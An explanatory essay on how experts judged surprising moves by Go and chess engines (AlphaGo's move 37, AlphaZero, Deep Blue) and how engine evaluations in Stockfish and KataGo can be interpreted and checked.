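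Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, makes the largest claim. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), he calls the move decisive and writes that a hundred or so moves later the stone was in exactly the right place to win the game. This is hard to assess because AlphaGo chose its later moves with that stone already on the board, and so made use of it. A stone at P7 would have led to a different game, and it might also have looked well placed a hundred moves later.

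People who followed the game closely don't agree that move 37 decided it. Redmond thought Lee had a good chance until the middle game and then played a few slack moves. Another professional, commentating around move 150, reportedly said Lee had made hardly any mistakes. The *Stonefight* post cites an expert commentary that had Lee ahead for several stretches after move 37, and concludes that the move did not win the game. Hassabis said AlphaGo was confident from about halfway through. According to the American Go E-Journal, professional commentators could not tell who was ahead at that point. Nobody could settle the question in March 2016, because the only available judge stronger than the professionals was AlphaGo itself.

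### One in ten thousand

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, had no more idea than the audience why the program had played move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol. After the game he looked up the calculation and found that the policy network's estimate of the probability that a human would play there was one in ten thousand.

Hassabis correctly described the figure a few days later on Google's blog as the chance of the move "being played by a human". Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the company's page about the project, has since shortened this to the chance of the move "being used", dropping the reference to a human. The figure is easily mistaken for AlphaGo's own chance of winning, but it can't have been that, because AlphaGo's makers had set it to resign long before its estimate fell so low. It also wasn't the chance that AlphaGo would play the move, which depended on the search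 as well.

Such a low probability gave P10 a tiny bonus in AlphaGo's search. Suppose the network had given some ordinary move a probability of 25% and the search rated the two moves equally. The ordinary move's bonus would start 2,500 times larger and shrink with each visit, so the search would first try P10 after about 2,500 visits to the ordinary move. AlphaGo examined many more lines than that on each turn, so it could reach such a move, but only just. Redmond had heard from the programmers that the move was "on the edge of AlphaGo's search".

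Once the search had tried P10, a high evaluation could make it keep returning to the move. In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable*, Bailey (2017) reasons that this evaluation most likely came from the value network, which had learned from self-play, because the policy AlphaGo used to finish its quick playouts also imitated people. Bailey concludes that the move was not inevitable. A second AlphaGo, trained in the same way but with different random choices, might never have learned that such moves were good, and even the AlphaGo in Seoul might not have sampled P10.

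If AlphaGo had chosen its moves with the probabilities the network assigned to human moves, the expected number of one-in-ten-thousand moves in 100 turns would have been 100 × 0.0001, or 0.01. This calculation counts only one particular move per turn, but a Go position typically has a couple of hundred unlikely moves, and people play one or another of them more often than the result suggests. Hassabis gave the same figure for a move Lee played in game four. The network learned from games on an online server, many of them between strong amateurs, so the figure does not directly measure what a top professional would do. An estimate that small is also hard to check, because a test would need tens of thousands of comparable positions.

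The one-in-ten-thousand figure is still the best available measure of how unforeseeable the move was. It corresponds to 13.3 bits of surprise, against 3.85 for Radjabov's unusual bishop move. But surprise depends on the predictor. David Wu, KataGo's main developer, reports in the LessWrong discussion *What was so great about Move 37* that a recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search, or 2 bits. Most of the surprise disappears when the network is trained to predict the choices of an engine's search, as KataGo's was, rather than human moves, as AlphaGo's was.

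### What vindicated it?

AlphaGo's win is the weakest evidence that P10 was the better move, although it is the evidence people usually cite. AlphaGo won four of the five games, so it would probably have won after a merely decent move too. Suppose its chance of winning was 80% with P10 and 78% with P7. A win would be almost equally likely either way, so one win is very little evidence about which move was better. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take more than 6,000 games from the position with each move.

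The move may also have helped for reasons unrelated to its quality. Lee spent 15 minutes, a sixth of his remaining time, on his reply. By the last quarter of the game he had one minute per move and seemed to stumble. A bad move that startled him as much would have taken up the same amount of time.

AlphaGo's own search is somewhat better evidence, because the program was very strong and had examined a great many continuations. But it rated every move it played above the alternatives, including the ones that lost game four, so its rating of move 37 is only as reliable as its ratings in general. Those were far from perfect, since AlphaGo Zero, a later version trained without human games, won 100–0 against the version that had played Lee, according to *AlphaGo*, a collection of game records at the Dutch research institute CWI.

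Later engines give the best evidence. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), from a service that analyzes Go games, reports that KataGo would have made another exchange first and then also played P10. This bears on Bailey's point too, because KataGo learned from its own games, separately from AlphaGo, so the move was not just a quirk of one training run.

Wu's account makes move 37, played at P10, seem less exceptional than its reputation. He writes that stronger engines' evaluations barely change over that move and the next few. He adds that Lee's reply was fine and that both sides had other options that were about equally good. Another contributor to the discussion ran the position through KataGo and found that P10 was a very good move but not the best one.

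The flat evaluation shouldn't count against the move. An engine evaluates a position on the assumption that the player will choose well, so even a brilliant move leaves the evaluation unchanged, and only mistakes change it much. But AlphaGo had alternatives that were about as good, so the move mattered less to the game than its fame suggests.

There is reason to trust the engines on move 37. Wu says that they are strongest in "smooth" positions, where many moves are plausible and no sharp fight decides the matter, and weakest in deep tactical calculation, where professionals can still sometimes outcalculate them. Move 37 belongs to the smooth kind. Its variations are simple enough, but it is hard to judge whether the resulting shapes will be useful over the next 50 to 100 moves. Wu does not think anyone, including an engine, could settle that by brute calculation. He also doubts that anyone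 could really explain it in words, and expects that professionals who now find such moves natural got that feeling from practice with engines.

Adoption by professionals is hardly relevant here, because the move suited one whole-board position that will not recur. Wu notes that later surprises from engines have had a much bigger effect on how professionals play. The experts were wrong to call the move a mistake, but those who later called it the move that won the game were probably wrong too.

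### The early 3-3 invasion

An opening can recur in thousands of games, which makes it easier to see whether experts change their minds. Go players often begin by taking a corner's star point, which is on the fourth line from both edges. The opponent can invade beneath it at the 3-3 point, on the third line from both edges. The invader gets the corner, and the other player gets a wall of stones facing the rest of the board.

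Teachers disapproved of playing at 3-3 early, when the board is empty and a wall can influence the most space. Xu Ying, a Chinese professional, recalled in The World of Chinese's *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (2017) that a child learning the game would never have been allowed to play there so soon.

AlphaGo began to invade early anyway, but it changed the sequence that followed, as *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) explains. In the textbook sequence, the invader then makes several exchanges along the second line, which secure the corner but also solidify the opponent's wall. AlphaGo left out these exchanges. Its corner was slightly less safe, but it could still escape along the side or finish the sequence later, and the opponent's wall was weaker.

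The old teaching was therefore partly right. The textbook sequence did give away too much in the opening, and teachers had condemned the first move because they assumed the rest of the sequence would follow. With Move 37, by contrast, Redmond objected to the move itself.

AlphaGo broke other rules in the same period. According to a Go proverb, there is only defeat on the second line. In one game AlphaGo placed six stones in a row there for only four points of territory. Baker and Fan explain that the row kept White's stones apart, and AlphaGo went on to win. In the "Magic Sword", a notoriously complicated corner sequence, AlphaGo often let itself be shut in and took territory as compensation. Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's top professionals, tried that line in a tournament and won. Each of these wins is a single game, so it is weak evidence for the same reason game two is.

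When Baker and Fan wrote in April 2017, at least one professional had tried the early 3-3 invasion in an official game. A month later Ke Jie imitated AlphaGo's play in his first game against it, to see how it would handle its own strategy, and lost by half a point. By October professionals were experimenting with the invasion in tournaments, but Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) reported that it had not brought clearly consistent victories, perhaps because players did not know how to follow it up. Professionals kept playing it, and it is now a standard opening.

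So professionals adopted the move without first seeing it win, relying mostly on the engines' evaluations. Wu points out that small opening advantages matter a great deal between top engines but very little between people, whose later mistakes are much larger. Tournament results could therefore hardly have shown whether the invasion was slightly good or slightly bad.

That limits what adoption can prove. The agreement of a thousand professionals would be strong evidence if each had worked out independently that the invasion was sound, but it adds little to the engines' opinion if they all play it because the same few engines recommend it. An amateur in the LessWrong discussion says the older answers to the invasion have basically disappeared at the amateur's level "because we have been told they are now bad", although the players there lack the skill to understand why.

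Professionals are better placed to notice if a recommended move keeps leading to positions they can't handle, so their acceptance is some evidence that the move is good. But some of their comments from 2017 went well beyond the evidence. Ke Jie said of AlphaGo's influence that "no move can't be played", and Zhou Ruiyang, another world champion, said much the same. Engines reject most legal moves in any position. They had shown that several specific prohibitions were mistaken, and players still needed a way to tell which.

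By then the first reaction to a strange AlphaGo move had reversed. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, the official commentary on a game the program played against itself, Fan assures the reader that White's 20th move is not a misprint.

### AlphaZero against Stockfish

In December 2017, DeepMind announced that AlphaZero had beaten the chess engine Stockfish without losing a game. AlphaZero's play surprised grandmasters in two ways. It gave up pawns and even pieces without any quick return, in exchange for active pieces that the opponent could not dislodge for a long time. It also often pushed a rook's pawn, one of the two that start at the edges of the board, towards the enemy king, where the pawn took away squares the king might later need.

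In one of the ten games that DeepMind published at the time, Stockfish's king was attacking one of AlphaZero's knights. AlphaZero made a quiet rook move elsewhere, let the king take the knight, and then advanced its rook's pawn. It had no forced checkmate, but won some forty moves later.

Players had always made sacrifices, but usually they could calculate what they would get back, or at least see an attack coming. Stockfish still evaluated positions with a handwritten formula at that time. If the compensation for a sacrificed knight came later than the last move Stockfish searched, the formula's score mostly reflected the missing knight.

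Stockfish rated these AlphaZero moves as mistakes, but grandmasters mostly did not. Peter Heine Nielsen, who coached Magnus Carlsen, said he had always wondered what it would be like if a superior species landed and showed people how it played chess, and now felt he knew. Kasparov was pleased that AlphaZero's dynamic style resembled his own. They first saw the moves in finished games, already knowing the score, and chess players had by then spent twenty years losing to machines. By contrast, Redmond had to judge AlphaGo's move 37 live, when most of the Go world still expected Lee to be the better player.

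In chess, the argument was about the conditions of AlphaZero's match against Stockfish. Stockfish had a fixed minute for every move, so it could not save time for difficult positions. It had no library of prepared openings and only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already examined, which was little for its 64 processor threads. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, objected to these settings and added that the version was a year old. The American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura doubted the result because AlphaZero ran on Google's specialized chips, which Stockfish could not use.

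DeepMind answered most of these objections a year later with a longer match, reported in *Science*. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds a move, and Stockfish had 32 gigabytes of memory and access to endgame tablebases, which give the exact result of positions with few pieces. DeepMind also reported beating a newer version of Stockfish and one with an opening library.

| Match | Games | AlphaZero won | Drawn | AlphaZero lost | Score | Implied rating lead |
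|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 100 | 28 | 72 | 0 | 64% | about 100 |
| 2018 | 1,000 | 155 | 839 | 6 | 57% | about 50 |

The critics had a point, since AlphaZero's implied lead roughly halved under better conditions. It was still clearly stronger, with 155 wins and 6 losses. No choice of settings could remove the difference in hardware, because the two programs needed different kinds of chip.

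A thousand games are much better evidence than Lee's one game, but they test AlphaZero's play as a whole, not any single sacrifice. AlphaZero might have won a given game because of the sacrifice or in spite of it. Grandmasters still learned from the games. The advance of the rook's pawn is one of the main themes of *Game Changer* (2019), Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan's book about AlphaZero's style. Carlsen said the same year that AlphaZero had influenced his play.

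The best check on a sacrifice is to analyze the position with a stronger engine, as Go players did with move 37. DeepMind never released AlphaZero, but today's Stockfish is far stronger than the version AlphaZero beat, and anyone can run it on the published games. Some of the sacrifices may turn out to have worked only because the older Stockfish defended badly. Today's Stockfish is not a fully independent check, because the neural network that replaced its handwritten evaluation formula was trained partly on positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, which uses AlphaZero's method. Its evaluations may therefore be biased toward AlphaZero's style of play.

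## Could experts tell a deep move from a mistake?

Experts often could not tell the difference. Strong players have rejected good moves, such as AlphaGo's move 37, and have also trusted engines that had just blundered. The world chess champion lost half a point in 1997 because he made the second mistake.

### The rook move in game one

Kasparov was winning the first game of his 1997 rematch with Deep Blue when, on move 44, the machine made a strange rook move that lost at once. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of its builders, explained in his 2002 book *Behind Deep Blue* that the program had chosen a rook check, which would have prolonged the game, but a bug made it play something else. A smaller version of the machine had lost a pawn to the same bug in a training game, and Hsu's colleague Joe Hoane fixed the bug that night. Murray Campbell, another builder, told the same story in the radio piece *Kasparov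 vs. Deep Blue* (Foo, 2014).

The evidence for the bug is good. Two members of the team describe it, and Hsu did so ten years before the story became famous. Neither had an obvious reason to invent an embarrassing fault.

The evidence about how the move affected Kasparov is much weaker. The statistician Nate Silver made the story famous in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), arguing that Kasparov had decided "the counterintuitive play must be a sign of superior intelligence" (quoted in Boyd). In Silver's account, Kasparov thought Deep Blue had seen a forced checkmate twenty or more moves away, and his awe of the machine ruined the rest of his match. Collins (2017) contrasts this with Kasparov's own version in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, a review of Kasparov's book about the match. Kasparov says he dismissed the move as the kind of inexplicable thing computers do in lost positions. Campbell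 had only heard that Kasparov's team stayed up analyzing the move, and he offers the rest as a theory, saying he doesn't know whether it is true.

There is some evidence that Kasparov's team took the move seriously. The English grandmaster John Nunn annotated the game in 1997, and Friedel (2014), in *The Man vs. The Machine documentary*, reprints his notes. Nunn analyzes up to sixteen more moves after the rook check that the machine rejected, and refers the reader to a piece on the same question by Friedel, who was on Kasparov's team. So someone close to Kasparov probably wondered why the machine had rejected the check, but this is far from showing that Kasparov was shaken.

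Later retellings have confused the story further. The journalist Klint Finley illustrated the bug with the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan's remark about an "incredibly refined move, of defending while ahead". Deep Blue was losing game one, so Seirawan can hardly have meant the rook move. In *Deep Blue's cheating move*, the chess writer Albert Silver (2015) connects the remark with game two, where it fits.

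But the misreading is easy to make. In the forum discussion *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, the chess programmer Robert Hyatt at first called the bug story nonsense. Another member said Hyatt had suggested that the rook move might have been the best one Deep Blue could find, which would have meant an incredibly deep search. Hyatt accepted the bug once someone quoted Hsu's book. If an experienced programmer could look for depth in a random move fifteen years later, Kasparov's team could have made the same mistake overnight.

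### The game Kasparov resigned

Game two is a better documented case of an expert trusting a machine too far, because Kasparov describes it himself in his 2017 book, *Deep Thinking*. Leto reproduces long passages from the book in a forum thread, *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*.

Kasparov had set a trap for Deep Blue. He expected it to grab pawns with its queen, as computers of the time usually did, which would have let his pieces back into the game. Instead, Deep Blue exchanged a pair of pawns and then made a quiet bishop move that shut his pieces in. Kasparov thought only the world's best players could find such a move, and after game three he suggested that people might have been helping the machine. In their match report, *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) write that Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's developers, was livid.

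The logs that IBM eventually published make the bishop move look much less mysterious. For most of the search, Deep Blue's top choice was the queen move that Kasparov expected, and it rated its own position about half a pawn better than his. When it searched one step deeper, the queen move's rating fell to 0.32 pawns, and the bishop move became the top choice at 0.37. Schaeffer and Plaat say this took about 15 minutes, but the log shows a little over three. Hyatt gave the position to his own engine, Crafty, which made the same switch within half a minute.

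The bishop move, which Kasparov thought no machine could find, had scored a twentieth of a pawn higher than the queen move. Albert Silver found that engines from 2015 agreed with Deep Blue's choices, but that the queen move was also strong if the bishop move followed it. Kasparov later wrote that the bishop move was not as superior as everyone had believed, and that he owed the Deep Blue team an apology.

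By then, being so impressed by Deep Blue had already led Kasparov to resign without working out a possible defence. On move 45, Deep Blue attacked his queen with a rook. He noticed that he could give up a bishop and start checking the white king with his queen, but he did not calculate what would follow. He reasoned that computers are good at seeing long series of checks, so Deep Blue would never have left its king exposed to them when it had simple ways to make it safe.

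Deep Blue had gone wrong one move earlier, when it answered a check by moving its king towards the center. Nunn marks this as a mistake and shows that retreating the king to the corner would have won. Kasparov mistook the exposed king for a sign that the machine had everything under control.

At lunch the next day, Kasparov's team told him that he could have drawn by perpetual check, a series of checks that the king cannot escape. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, the drawing line ran slightly deeper than Deep Blue could search. Kasparov was sure he would never have resigned like that against a human. His aide Mig Greengard told Foo that a computer "gets the benefit of the doubt", and asked how anything could "play like God, then play like an idiot in the same game".

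The draw has survived scrutiny, but nobody has proved it, and the position has twenty pieces, far too many for a tablebase. The Independent printed the main line in May 1997, along with a correction. One computer had found a way for White to avoid the checks, and further analysis then found a pawn move that saved Black. In 2007 someone using the engine Rybka found another winning attempt for White. Ten years later, MikeGL answered it in the *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997* thread with a line that Stockfish rates as exactly level. One participant still insisted that White wins, and Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* calls the position only "possibly drawn".

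The position was therefore very likely a draw, but the drawing moves were hard to find. Kasparov would have needed a series of precise moves after four hours of play, and might have lost anyway.

### When Nunn objected

Experts also condemned several of Deep Blue's moves in the same match. *Komodo 8* (Albert Silver, 2014) checks such criticism by comparing Nunn's notes with the choices of Komodo, one of the strongest engines of 2014.

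| Deep Blue's move | Nunn's objection | Komodo's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Game three, move 16 (king) | no constructive plan | other moves, though the position stays level |
| Game four, move 22 (pawn) | no visible purpose | the same move |
| Game four, move 23 (knight) | "floundering" | the same move |
| Game four, move 24 (pawn) | "very ugly" | the same move |
| Game four, move 26 (pawn) | inconsistent with move 24 | a different move |

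Komodo's analysis supported Deep Blue on three of the five moves and Nunn, more or less, on the other two. Albert Silver picked the positions for an article that also advertised Komodo, so the proportion means little. Komodo rated the game-four positions as close to level, so the differences it found between moves there may be slight. Deep Blue later got into serious trouble in that game, so Nunn may have been right that Deep Blue's play lacked a plan, even if each move was reasonable.

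Still, Nunn's objections seem to have been right a fair part of the time. He was a former top-ten player judging an engine only slightly better than the world champion.

### Lee's move 78

AlphaGo had already won the match in Seoul before its fourth game against Lee. Go Magic estimates that it was about ten points ahead in the middle of that game when Lee played move 78, wedging a white stone between black ones in the center. AlphaGo answered badly, and Lee won after 180 moves. In Google's running account of the match, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), Redmond calls the move "really brilliant" and credits it with the win.

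Stronger engines have since shown that Lee's move 78 should not have worked. Go Magic reports that AlphaGo was still comfortably ahead after it and needed only to find the right reply. The commentators had therefore overrated the move, at least in theory. But Lee was losing, and a sound move that left him ten points behind would have lost too, so he needed to set a problem that AlphaGo might fail to solve. KataGo did not take this kind of gamble when it was behind against Shin Jin-seo.

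AlphaGo made its mistake on move 79. Hassabis wrote on Twitter that the value network still put AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70% then, and that the estimate dropped only around move 87. For about eight moves, anyone relying on the program's evaluation would have thought it was comfortably ahead when it was in serious trouble.

The usual explanation is that the policy network had given move 78 a probability of one in ten thousand, so the search had barely considered it. That can explain why AlphaGo allowed the move, but not why it replied badly, because by move 79 the stone was on the board and every line of the search started from there. The search must have missed something later in the sequence, or the value network must have misjudged the positions it led to. David Ormerod of the site Go Game Guru suspected the search was at fault. He argued that it spends little time on lines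 that look irrelevant and can overlook one where the outcome depends on a single precise sequence.

After the estimate fell, AlphaGo's play got worse. It made threats that Lee could easily answer, including some it might have needed later. Go players save such threats for a ko, a fight in which the two sides take turns recapturing a single stone and must make a threat elsewhere before each recapture. Go Magic describes AlphaGo's play then as hesitant and inconsistent. Players who discussed the game online could not see how using up its own threats would have helped AlphaGo, even against an opponent as strong as itself. But Redmond called AlphaGo's play in the game overall interesting and good.

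The critics were right about these moves, but they had an easier job than Redmond had with move 37 because they could see right away what AlphaGo had given up.

In game five, Redmond thought that AlphaGo's 48th move looked like a mistake, similar to the one in game four. Hassabis wrote during the game that AlphaGo had made a bad mistake early on by missing a known tactical trick. But Google's summary afterwards suggested that the early move "could have been a creative and effective new move".

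AlphaGo won after 280 moves, in a game so close that commentators kept changing their minds about who was ahead. The win doesn't prove that move 48 was sound, just as the win in game two didn't prove that move 37 was best. Hassabis's verdict deserves more weight than the summary because he had good reason to defend the program, yet he named a specific thing it had missed.

### Slack moves

Other AlphaGo moves looked like mistakes because observers assumed the wrong goal. Go players usually judge a move by the points it gains, but AlphaGo's training rewarded a win by half a point as much as a win by fifty.

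Suppose AlphaGo is ahead and has two options. One wins by about 20 points 90% of the time, and the other wins by about 2 points 97% of the time. A player counting points would be drawn to the first, but AlphaGo would choose the second. Players call such moves slack, because they seem to give points away for nothing.

Anyone who knows that an engine like AlphaGo tries to maximize its chance of winning, not its margin, can predict that it will play slack moves, but not which ones. These moves should come when it is ahead and should simplify the position. Go Magic describes AlphaGo finishing the first game in Seoul this way, with conservative choices and a modest final lead.

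Lee seems to have misread this habit before the match. He studied the games against Fan Hui, where AlphaGo sometimes settled for safe territory when it could have pressed for more. According to Go Magic, he thought its play looked timid and wondered only whether he would win 5–0 or 4–1. He was partly right, because stronger engines have since found real mistakes in those games, and AlphaGo improved a great deal in the five months before it played him. But it is hard to judge a player's full strength from games it wins easily.

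The same goal may explain some of the strange moves at the end of game four. When an engine is losing and every move has about the same small chance of saving the game, it has no reason to keep the score close. It may then choose a hopeless threat because its search found a few lines in which the opponent doesn't answer it. A human in that position would try to set a more plausible trap.

Someone could excuse any bad move by saying that the engine maximizes only its chance of winning, but AlphaGo was winning when it played move 79, a mistake that lost the game. A slack move should leave the engine safely ahead, and a professional can often check that by counting the territory.

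### When to trust an objection

When an expert thinks an engine has made a mistake, the chance that the expert is right depends heavily on how often the engine makes mistakes.

Say the engine errs on one move in 200, and the expert objects to 90% of its errors and 10% of its good moves. In 10,000 moves, the engine makes 50 errors, and the expert objects to 45 of them. The expert also objects to 995 of the 9,950 good moves. Of the 1,040 objections, only 45 are right, which is about 4%. By Bayes' rule,

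P(error | objection) = (0.005 × 0.9) / (0.005 × 0.9 + 0.995 × 0.1) ≈ 0.043.

Although the expert in this example is a good judge, their objections are wrong about 22 times for each time they are right, because good moves far outnumber errors. An objection is still informative because it raises the chance of an error from 0.5% to 4.3%, whereas a move the expert accepts has only about a 1 in 1,800 chance of being an error.

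The answer changes quickly if the engine errs more often:

| How often the engine errs | Chance that an objection is right |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% |
| 2% | 16% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 30% | 79% |

With these numbers, the expert should side with the engine when it errs on fewer than one move in ten, and with their own judgment when it errs more often. Nunn had more reason to trust his objections to Deep Blue than a grandmaster today would have to trust the same objections to Stockfish.

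An engine's error rate also varies by position. The figure of one in 200 would be an average over the positions it usually faces. AlphaGo's training probably included few positions like the one after move 78. If the engine errs 30% of the time in such a position, the same expert's objection is right 79% of the time. Later engines turned out to err often in whole classes of positions.

Unfamiliar positions can confuse the expert as well. If the expert now catches only 60% of the engine's errors and objects to 20% of its good moves, only about 56% of the objections are right, even when the engine errs on 30% of its moves.

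In practice, the expert doesn't know the error rate and has to guess what kind of position is on the board. One sign that the engine may go wrong is an opponent's move that it had considered very unlikely. Another is a clear error, since its cause may still affect the next few moves. Before the 1997 match, Kasparov had not seen a single game by the new Deep Blue, so he had no record for estimating how often it went wrong. Within one game he went from setting it traps to assuming that it could not overlook a series of checks.

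An expert's objection is also better evidence of a mistake when it rests on a specific refutation than when the expert merely dislikes the look of the move. Experts dislike the look of many good moves, as Redmond did with move 37, but they rarely believe they have refuted one. Suppose an expert can refute only half of the engine's errors, and wrongly believes they have refuted one good move in a thousand. Even if the engine errs on only one move in 200, a claimed refutation is right about 72% of the time.

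Kasparov could have looked for that kind of evidence in game two by working through the queen checks. Resigning guaranteed him zero points, so even a 4% chance that Deep Blue had overlooked something was reason enough to play on, although that would have used some energy he wanted to save for the next game.

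## What does an engine's evaluation mean, and can anyone check it?

An engine's evaluation of a position is an estimate of how the game would end if players as strong as the engine played on from there. Anyone can check it fully when only a few pieces are left, or when the engine has found a forced win short enough to follow. In most other positions, people can sometimes prove an evaluation wrong, but they can't prove it right.

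### What +1.00 means in Stockfish

Stockfish's neural network rates the position at the end of each line, and the search works backwards from those ratings. It keeps the highest-rated move on Stockfish's turns and the lowest-rated reply on the opponent's. The rating that remains is the evaluation, and it comes from the position at the end of a single line, which players call the main line.

Stockfish can look far ahead only by skipping nearly all possible lines of play. According to its developers' FAQ, by depth 50 (fifty single moves ahead), version 15.1 considered an average of about 1.5 moves per turn. That gives about 640 million positions, whereas 35 moves per turn would give more than 10⁷⁷. Because it skips so much, Stockfish sometimes misses a short forced checkmate that a complete search would have found at a lower depth.

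Engines used to give evaluations in pawns or centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), so a score of +1.00 meant an advantage worth about one pawn. In December 2022, Stockfish's developers redefined +1.00 in version 15.1 to mean a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent.

The developers work out these chances from fast games that Stockfish plays against itself. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) records an update from September 2026, based on about two million games. With a typical amount of material on the board, the chance of winning at an evaluation of *x* is now about

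W(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^((1 − *x*)/0.2)).

The chance of losing is W(−*x*), and the remaining games are draws. Lichess uses a much flatter curve, fitted to games between people. The forum question *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?* quotes the Lichess formula and asks why the two curves differ so much.

| Evaluation | Stockfish wins | Draw | Stockfish's expected score | Lichess's estimate for people |
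|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.7% | 98.7% | 50% | 50% |
| +0.50 | 8% | 92% | 54% | 55% |
| +1.00 | 50% | 50% | 75% | 59% |
| +1.50 | 92% | 8% | 96% | 63% |
| +2.00 | 99% | 1% | nearly 100% | 68% |

At +2.00, a game between two copies of Stockfish is practically over, but in a human game the side with that advantage can expect only about two-thirds of the points. The comparison is rough because the human figure comes from Lichess's formula, which is older than the current Stockfish scale. The September update alone raised a score of +0.78 to about +1.00 without changing any of the moves Stockfish would play.

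Different kinds of position can also get the same score. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains that the program's older networks counted a draw as half a win. An even score could therefore mean a dead draw or a wild position that either side might win. Since July 2019, Leela's networks have estimated the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately.

### Win rate and points of lead in KataGo

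KataGo shows a win rate and a lead in points. The name "win rate" comes from older Go programs, in which, as dfan, in *On the accuracy of winrates*, points out, it was the share of quick simulated games that a move won. KataGo plays no such games. Its network estimates the chances in every position the search visits, and the win rate is a running average of those estimates. KataGo's documentation gives the standard rule for the value of a position *n* as

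V(*n*) = (*v*(*n*) + Σ V(*c*) N(*c*)) / (1 + Σ N(*c*)),

where *v*(*n*) is the network's own estimate, the sums run over the positions *c* that are one move further on, and N(*c*) is the number of visits to each. KataGo also adjusts the network's estimates when searches of similar positions have shown them to be off in one direction.

An average changes more slowly than an evaluation produced by Stockfish's method. Suppose KataGo has visited a move 1,000 times at an average win rate of 90% and then finds a reply that cuts the win rate to 10%. It needs another 1,000 visits at 10% to bring the average down to 50%. Stockfish would lower its evaluation as soon as it had confirmed the reply.

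KataGo's users once argued over its estimate of the lead in points. In *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, emerus complained that KataGo showed one player more than five points behind by move 41 in about a tenth of professional games, which emerus found ludicrous. The figure was then the average final margin in games KataGo would play against itself. David Wu, who posts as lightvector, offered to replace it with the number of points that would make the game fair.

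The two figures can be far apart. Suppose Black will probably lose by 3 points but has a 20% chance of capturing a large group and winning by 60. Black's average margin is 0.2 × 60 − 0.8 × 3, or 9.6 points ahead, although Black loses four games in five. Giving Black about 3 extra points would make the game fair, so Black is about 3 points behind on Wu's definition. KataGo now reports a lead defined this way. In *Score mean versus probability*, Wu still advises care when a large group might live or die, because the result can then change by many points and KataGo may be unsure of it.

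### The same position between people

The position in which Kasparov resigned game two against Deep Blue shows how a chess evaluation can mislead. Stockfish evaluates it as level, which means that two copies of the engine would almost certainly draw from there. But White has many safe ways to keep trying to win, while Black has few ways to hold the draw, so if grandmasters played on from there, White would probably win a good number of games and Black very few.

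In one of the Go positions emerus complained about, a professional is five points behind after 41 moves. If the final margin between engines varies around five points with a standard deviation of 3, the leader wins about 95% of the time. If the standard deviation between two people is 20, because they make larger mistakes over the remaining 200 moves, the leader wins only about 60% of the time. KataGo's five-point estimate could be exactly right, and the professional who is behind would still have about a 40% chance of winning.

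A lead is an even less reliable sign of who will win when the players are unequal. According to an interview published by Lantz, professionals who receive a two-stone handicap against the Chinese engine FineArt online lose about 90% of their games, even though an engine would rate their head start as a nearly certain win.

### Following the main line and searching longer

The simplest way to check an evaluation is to play through the main line. If it ends in checkmate or with an extra rook, a player can see why the number is high and can test other defenses against the engine. If it ends in a quiet position, the number still depends on the network's estimate of that position, twenty moves later. The main line also can't show a strong reply that the engine has overlooked, so the player has to find that reply unaided. KataGo's number is an average over thousands of other positions, so the main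 line doesn't account for it.

Letting the engine search longer usually improves the evaluation, and it exposes mistakes that come from not looking far enough ahead. It helps less when the network misjudges all the positions the search reaches. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, tested this with Go endings in which the board divides into small separate areas, so another program can calculate the exact result. They used 22 difficult problems from a book on the mathematics of Go. White can win each one by half a point.

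With 100 visits per move, KataGo found a winning move in about 74% of the problems. Husna and Müller then doubled the search ten times, to 102,400 visits. The success rate rose at first and then fell. In one problem only a single move wins, and KataGo ranked other moves higher at every number of visits. It gave White less than a 40% chance of winning in a position that White wins by force. In a modified version of another problem, it found a winning move after about 1,600 visits and later switched to a losing one.

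KataGo's win rates in that second problem were high for both winning and losing moves, so further searching could not separate them. These composed problems are much harder than ordinary endings, but they show that an evaluation may stay the same for a long time and still be wrong. Chess has similar cases, such as a puzzle in *Chess AI* (2021) in which Leela had not found a forced checkmate after examining 60 million positions.

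### Asking another engine, or playing the position out

A second engine is a good check if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared the two engines' choices with endgame tablebases, and the results show that their networks had different weaknesses. Without any search, Stockfish's network threw away the win in 12,759 of about 785,000 won positions with a rook on each side, while Leela's did so in 1,839. With a queen against a bishop, Stockfish's made 787 mistakes in about 702,000 won positions and Leela's made 2,638. These totals don't show which engine is better, because Stockfish ran at a rating setting of 2850, far below its full strength.

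Training Stockfish on Leela's evaluations makes the two engines less independent. Stockfish's developers announced with version 18 that they can now use more than 100 billion of these evaluations. Suppose each engine misjudges one position in a hundred. If their errors are unrelated, both will misjudge the same position about once in 10,000. If Stockfish has inherited half of Leela's errors, they will do so about once in 200. Disagreement is still a clear sign that at least one engine is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that both are right than it would be if their errors were unrelated.

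Players can also have an engine play the position out against itself many times. This gives actual results instead of an estimate, and it can reveal a position that the engine rates as winning but keeps drawing, such as a fortress, where the stronger side cannot get through the weaker side's defense. A hundred games measure a 50% chance of winning only to within about ten percentage points, and getting within one point takes about 10,000 games.

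Playing more games does not remove errors that both sides share. If the engine fails to find a strong defense, it won't play it in any of the games. Husna and Müller avoided this problem by having KataGo play against the exact solver. In one set of endings easier than the 22 problems, KataGo won 90.8% of the games it started from winning positions. It failed to win the other games because of mistakes that an opponent with the same weakness might not have exploited.

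### Tables of exact results

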